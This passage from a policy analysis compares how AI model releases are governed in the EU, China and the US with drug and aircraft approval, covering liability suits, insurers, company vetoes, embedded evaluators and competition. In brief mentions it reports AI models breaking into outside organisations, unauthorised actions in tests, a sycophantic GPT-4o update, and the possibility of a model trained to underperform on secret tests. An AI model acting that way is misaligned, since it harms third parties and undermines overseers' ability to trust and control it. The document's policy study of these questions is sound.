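The European Union also lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval, which it requires for new cars. A developer has to tell the European Commission within two weeks when a model's training computation passes the threshold above which the law presumes the model could do large-scale harm. The developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promised to send the Commission a safety report on each such model by the time they launch it.

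After a model launches, the Commission can evaluate it, require its developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that disobeys up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum for a first violation in New York. Developers of models launched before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

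China comes closest to requiring approval before sale. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its model with the internet regulator before it offers the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after the regulator had cleared a first group of services. By the end of 2024, more than 300 services had registered.

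Under a national standard that took effect in November 2025, the company must test the model on at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The first category of unacceptable answers is content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and breaches of privacy. A delay under these rules is therefore only partly about safety. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights for foreigners to download.

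### Next to drugs and aircraft

| Rule, December 2026 | If the authority does nothing | Who has to prove their case | Published standard | Same for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug and aircraft approval | No sale | The maker | Yes | Yes |
| US review framework | Release goes ahead | Nobody, since officials run their own tests | No | No, open-weight models are exempt |
| Commerce's export letters | Sale continues until a letter arrives, then stops | In practice, the developer | No | No, each letter goes to one company |
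| California, New York, Illinois | Release goes ahead | The state, after a violation | Yes | Among large developers |
| EU | Release goes ahead | The Commission, before it restricts a model | Yes, in broad terms | Yes, above the threshold |
| China | No public service | The provider | Yes, mostly about content | Yes, for public services in China |

The American framework most resembles the FDA's 60-day rule before 1962, except that a developer that joins the review can launch after 30 days. Frances Kelsey could stop the 60-day clock on thalidomide by telling Merrell its evidence was insufficient, but the order gives reviewers no such power. If they have doubts on day 30, they can ask the company to wait, as they did with GPT-5.6, or turn to the Commerce Department.

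The export letter of 12 June shifted the burden of proof to Anthropic. The company had not previously needed to prove to the government that Fable 5 was safe, but now it had to satisfy officials who had not put their evidence in writing. Merrell, by contrast, knew that Kelsey wanted better evidence than it had sent her.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping its tests of computer attacks secret. Publishing them might reveal which weaknesses worry it most, and a developer could train a model to do badly on them. The 737 MAX also shows that a product can pass every listed test and still be unsafe. But the White House could keep the tests classified and still tell developers what is expected of them, as the FDA does when it tells every company what kind of evidence it needs. It could publish the procedure, the time limits and a route for appeals.

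Equal treatment matters most when companies are racing each other, as Boeing and Airbus were, and both of them needed certificates. In June the Commerce Department suspended one company's models but left on sale weaker models that could reproduce the behaviour it objected to. The exemption for open-weight models makes this unequal treatment permanent, even though developers can't recall those models. War on the Rocks warned that each unpredictable pause pushes customers towards cheaper Chinese models.

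Open models are less capable than the best American ones, which makes the exemption less dangerous for now. But in Anthropic's tests, eight models wrote the same demonstration as Fable 5, and one of them was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights.

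## Liability, vetoes, reputation and competition at AI developers

The US government has intervened over only a few models, so frontier developers usually decide when to sell their models. Courts, insurers, boards and customers may still give them reasons to wait, but competition gives them reasons to sell sooner.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

In the United States, people harmed by a chatbot can sue its developer, but nobody knows what share of the harm developers will pay for. So λ in the waiting condition is above zero but very uncertain.

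Megan Garcia sued Google and the start-up Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of the start-up's chatbots, killed himself. The companies argued that a chatbot's words are protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the case on that ground and let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so no higher court ruled on either point.

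Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son's suicide. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024, the day before Google was due to present new AI products, and squeezed months of safety testing into a week. The Washington Post had reported in 2024 that OpenAI staff felt pressed to finish the tests that quickly. OpenAI said that the launch had been stressful for its safety team but that it had cut no corners. It denies causing Raine's death. Seven more lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 also alleged that the launch was premature.

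If a jury accepts this claim, it will have found that OpenAI set its schedule in response to a rival's launch date, much as Boeing did in response to Airbus's order from American Airlines. California juries can award punitive damages when a company knowingly disregards safety, so an internal message about cutting tests short could lead to damages larger than the compensation for the injury. Statements by outside testers could also help plaintiffs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, said in April 2025 that it had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

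Lawsuits have probably helped change products already on sale. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued. In November 2025 Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, though legislators and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were also pressing the company. Neither step delayed a new model, and none of the developers in the last two sections gave fear of lawsuits as a reason for delaying a release.

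Large payments don't seem to slow AI developers down. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied from pirate sites. That same month it raised $13 billion from investors and released a new model.

The families also have better evidence of what caused the harm than most victims of a frontier model would. Vioxx patients could rarely show what had caused their heart attacks, but the Raines have a record of their son's conversations. A hospital attacked by a hacker would have to find the hacker, learn which model had helped, and show that the attack would have failed without it. If weaker models give the same help, as eight did in Anthropic's test of the Fable 5 method, the developer has a good defence. Courts also often hold that a criminal's deliberate act breaks the link between a maker's carelessness and the harm. A developer has no outside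 criminal to blame when its own model breaks into another company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

### The European directive

The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the technology makes a case too hard to prove, the court can presume the defect or the causal link. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. Member states can no longer cap the total a maker pays.

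The directive offers a family like the Raines a much easier route than an American lawsuit, but it does little about the harms that made Anthropic and OpenAI hold back Mythos Preview and Astra. Only individuals can claim, so a company would need to rely on another law if a model broke into its systems. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

A maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless an EU member state has removed that defence. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A developer's defence could therefore be strongest against claims over the most serious failures. The European Commission had planned a companion directive to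 make negligence claims over AI easier, but announced in 2025 that it would drop the plan.

### Insurers

In 1976 vaccine makers refused to bottle the swine flu vaccine because insurers had excluded it. Insurers have now begun to exclude generative AI. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude injuries caused by generative AI from ordinary business policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that three large insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to offer their own exclusions.

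These clauses mostly concern the hospitals, banks and shops that use AI. A hospital with such a policy may put off buying an AI system, so insurers can reduce a developer's sales without dealing with the developer. That gives developers some reason to make products insurers will cover, but it doesn't let insurers stop a launch.

AI developers have little insurance to lose. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though another of its sources put the figure much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. The vaccine makers earned little per dose and would not start without insurance. AI developers expect enormous revenue and already sell their products with very little insurance, and no law requires them to buy more.

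A law requiring AI developers to carry insurance could give insurers the power they had over the swine flu vaccine in 1976. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports law professor Gabriel Weil's argument that proposals for developers to pay private organisations to verify their safety would reward lenient grading, and that compulsory insurance could solve the problem. An insurer that graded leniently would have to pay for its mistakes. But insurers would find claims over AI as hard to price as those over the vaccine. They might refuse to cover safe models too, and Congress would then face the same choice as in 1976.

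### Who can stop a release

OpenAI has the clearest veto on paper. It reorganised its for-profit business in October 2025 under conditions agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the company and appoints its directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

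The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive. The committee's other members sat on both boards when the agreement was made, and the Foundation owned about a quarter of the company, so the committee is only partly independent of the company's commercial interests. It is also not publicly known to have refused a release, so it is hard to tell how it would behave under pressure.

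An earlier OpenAI board used a stronger power when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The dispute was about whether the board could trust Altman, not about a launch, but it showed that employees and investors can make a formal power unusable. The committee now has some outside support, because the attorneys general could go to court if the company broke the agreement.

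Below the committee, a group of OpenAI employees reviews the evidence on dangerous capabilities and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Anthropic's arrangement is similar but has no outside committee with a stated power to halt a model. Under its October 2024 safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, co-founder Jared Kaplan, decided whether safeguards were good enough for release. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares, can choose a majority of Anthropic's board. It could replace directors who ignored a danger, but that takes far longer than a launch.

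Google DeepMind's safety framework allows the general release of a model with dangerous capabilities only after a company governance body has accepted the case for its safety, so the written default is not to release such a model. But the people on these bodies work for Google, and a manager reportedly overruled reviewers to launch Bard in 2023.

### Outside assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. Companies also pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what such evaluators may see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding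 its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic is paying Accenture, which is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet.

The arrangement with METR is stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. The team has company laptops and offices, and sees roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require it to remove certain kinds of information, and METR may say whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR takes no payment for the work and no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report.

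Anthropic compared the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. But those examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research with catastrophic results was very low, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. But it found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no".

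In October, METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's claim that misaligned behaviour by its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do worse, but they called the report's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They also doubted that their own methods would detect a higher risk. METR had agreed to this review before the new terms, so Anthropic could still have vetoed it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported that Anthropic removed nothing, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

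METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, came closer to disagreeing with Anthropic. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The review appeared nearly four months after that date, too late to hold any of those models back. The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but outsiders now have to trust METR's judgment without seeing much of the evidence behind it.

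METR has never told Anthropic "no", but it has told the company several times that a conclusion was probably right but poorly supported. A reviewer with the power to refuse approval, as Frances Kelsey had with thalidomide, would have asked for better evidence before approving.

OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its own assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire examines the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

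The terms of Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI are narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's September promise of employee-level access.

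The most important term may be that Transluce will give its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee and can take complaints there directly. The committee would otherwise depend largely on what the company's staff tell it. Having its own source of evidence would make it more like a drug trial's data monitoring board.

| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's officers | Google's councils | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
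|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the schedule | Partly | No | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Own access to the data | Partly, and improving | Yes | Yes | Broad | Narrow |
| Limit set beforehand | Yes, but OpenAI can rewrite it | Yes, but Anthropic can rewrite it | Yes, but Google can rewrite it | None that binds a launch | None that binds a launch |
| "No" as the default | Only at high risk levels | Only at high risk levels | Only at high risk levels | No | No |
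| Public cost of overruling | High | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |

OpenAI's committee scores best, and together with its assessors it has most of what a binding veto needs, but it lacks a link between findings and launches. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Google has announced nothing as extensive, but it joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot that gave METR access to each company's most capable internal models, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

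### What customers can see

Users can spot some chatbot faults quickly. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days of users' complaints. But customers don't always push for caution. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, so many users protested that it brought the model back for paying subscribers. A few weeks later, the Raines sued over the model.

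Customers couldn't see most of the faults that worried developers in 2026. Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's models before OpenAI realised what they had done. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three organisations, in one case as early as April, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its tests. Most of the potential harm also falls on people who aren't customers, which is the exception Polinsky and Shavell made to their argument.

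There is little evidence on whether developers lose or gain users by waiting. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei counts the Mythos delay among steps that were "very costly to us commercially". Mowshowitz accepts that the steps were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. Any loss of customers from the delay did not stop Anthropic from planning a share offering expected to value it at more than $2 trillion.

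Customers have rewarded Anthropic for a different kind of restraint. Its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's free chart in the United States around the end of February 2026, after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. Newspapers covered that dispute on their front pages for days, but few ordinary users would notice a nine-week delay to a model they had never tried.

### Investors, regulators and staff

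Anthropic filed a public prospectus in October, and OpenAI is also expected to sell shares. Going public should make it more expensive for a developer to hide faults. American law lets shareholders sue over a misleading prospectus, and Karpoff, Lee and Martin found that deceiving investors costs a company far more in lost reputation than in penalties. An AI developer that concealed a serious incident would deceive its investors as well as endanger the public.

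But investors also dislike delays. Some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI, Axios reported, citing The Information, though another investor found the warnings credible. Once a company is listed, it also has quarterly forecasts to meet. In Kim's study, the drug companies under the most pressure to meet their forecasts were the slowest to recall drugs.

The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios reported later that month that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The inquiry makes it riskier for companies to break public promises about safety, and may also lead them to promise less. The FTC's case against Zoom ended without a fine, but Anthropic has said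 that this inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers argued that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. Anthropic markets itself partly on safety, so the criticism targets what distinguishes it from competitors. It is too early to say whether the statement mattered to any customers.

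Developers may fear for their reputation among employees most, because employees can see faults that customers can't and competitors are eager to hire them. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in 2026, as did Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, and Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, two former leaders of safety work, according to Axios. Axios does not give their reasons, so the departures are weak evidence that OpenAI was careless. But if Andrew Freedman of Fathom is right that more researchers would have left without OpenAI's August pause, reputation among staff helped cause a safety postponement.

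### Promises that depend on rivals

Competition affects every frontier developer, and the developers account for it in their safety rules. In its original 2023 framework, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a set of goals, regular risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Time, Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

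Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A promise that only one company keeps may achieve little, but competitors could see from this one that a serious rival would wait, which they need to know if they are to wait too. The promise could also have become legally binding under California's SB 53. Nathan Calvin, the critic to whom Amodei was replying, complained that Anthropic had also written a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with nothing binding on the internal use of models.

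OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

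The clause makes sense when attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, because a delay then protects few people. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard. Google's framework also says that its approach may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protections.

Open-weight models limit how long a delay can be useful. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If that is right, a developer that holds back a dangerous ability has perhaps three to six months before anyone can download something similar. Anthropic's nine weeks and OpenAI's 27 days fit within that time, so both companies could wait without China's cooperation, but a year-long delay could not work without it.

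### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It says that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, but does not ask anyone to slow down now. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

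Mowshowitz gives the open letter's text and reports 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. In an early tally by company, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Staff of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, were notably absent.

Critics doubted the signatories' motives. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky: "It is their company. They could just stop." Others suspected large companies of trying to shut out smaller ones, or asked why China would wait. Sinofsky is right about the chief executives and chief scientists, who do have the power to stop. Whether it would help for one company to stop alone depends on which of the two games in the two-company example they are playing.

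### Which game fits

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, the more pessimistic of the two games. In the assurance game, a company waits if it is confident enough that its rival will wait too. In the earlier example, it had to be at least 73% confident.

The evidence suggests that a short delay to a finished model is not a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and OpenAI held back Astra, each without any promise from the other. A company that waits alone loses relatively little, because it can still use the model for its own research and keep selling the previous one.

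Pausing training, unlike delaying a launch, sets the developer back in building the next model as well as in selling the current one. If AI speeds up AI research, the developer may also fall further behind over time. OpenAI's general pause was short and partial, and Anthropic did not join it. This is what one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma, though Anthropic may simply have believed that its models were safer.

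The developers say they would slow down if others did, and the letter asks for the tools to make that possible. These statements fit the assurance version better, but they are weak evidence because companies in either game would make them. Accepting checks that would expose cheating would be stronger evidence. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the labs want neutral, government-backed rules that can verify a slowdown. Anthropic has taken a step in that direction by giving METR access. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a step back, because a rival most needs to know whether OpenAI is still training and using unreleased models.

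It is also harder for a developer to be sure that all its rivals will wait when it has more of them. Suppose it has three rivals that decide independently, and any one of them could take its customers by launching. To be 73% sure that all three will wait, it has to be about 90% sure of each. With six rivals, it has to be about 95% sure of each to have the same overall confidence. The six would probably include xAI and at least one Chinese company.

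Repeated dealings could sustain an agreement even in a prisoner's dilemma, since developers release new models every few months and could punish a cheat in the next round. A developer that expected automated research to give it a permanent lead would have less reason to fear punishment, and the letter's signatories were worried about that kind of research.

The companies also can't simply agree to slow down, because a pact between competitors to hold back products may break antitrust law. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, mentioned antitrust as one of the obstacles to coordination. The vaccine makers' 2020 pledge avoided the problem because it only committed them to meet a regulator's standard. AI developers in the United States have no such published standard to pledge to.
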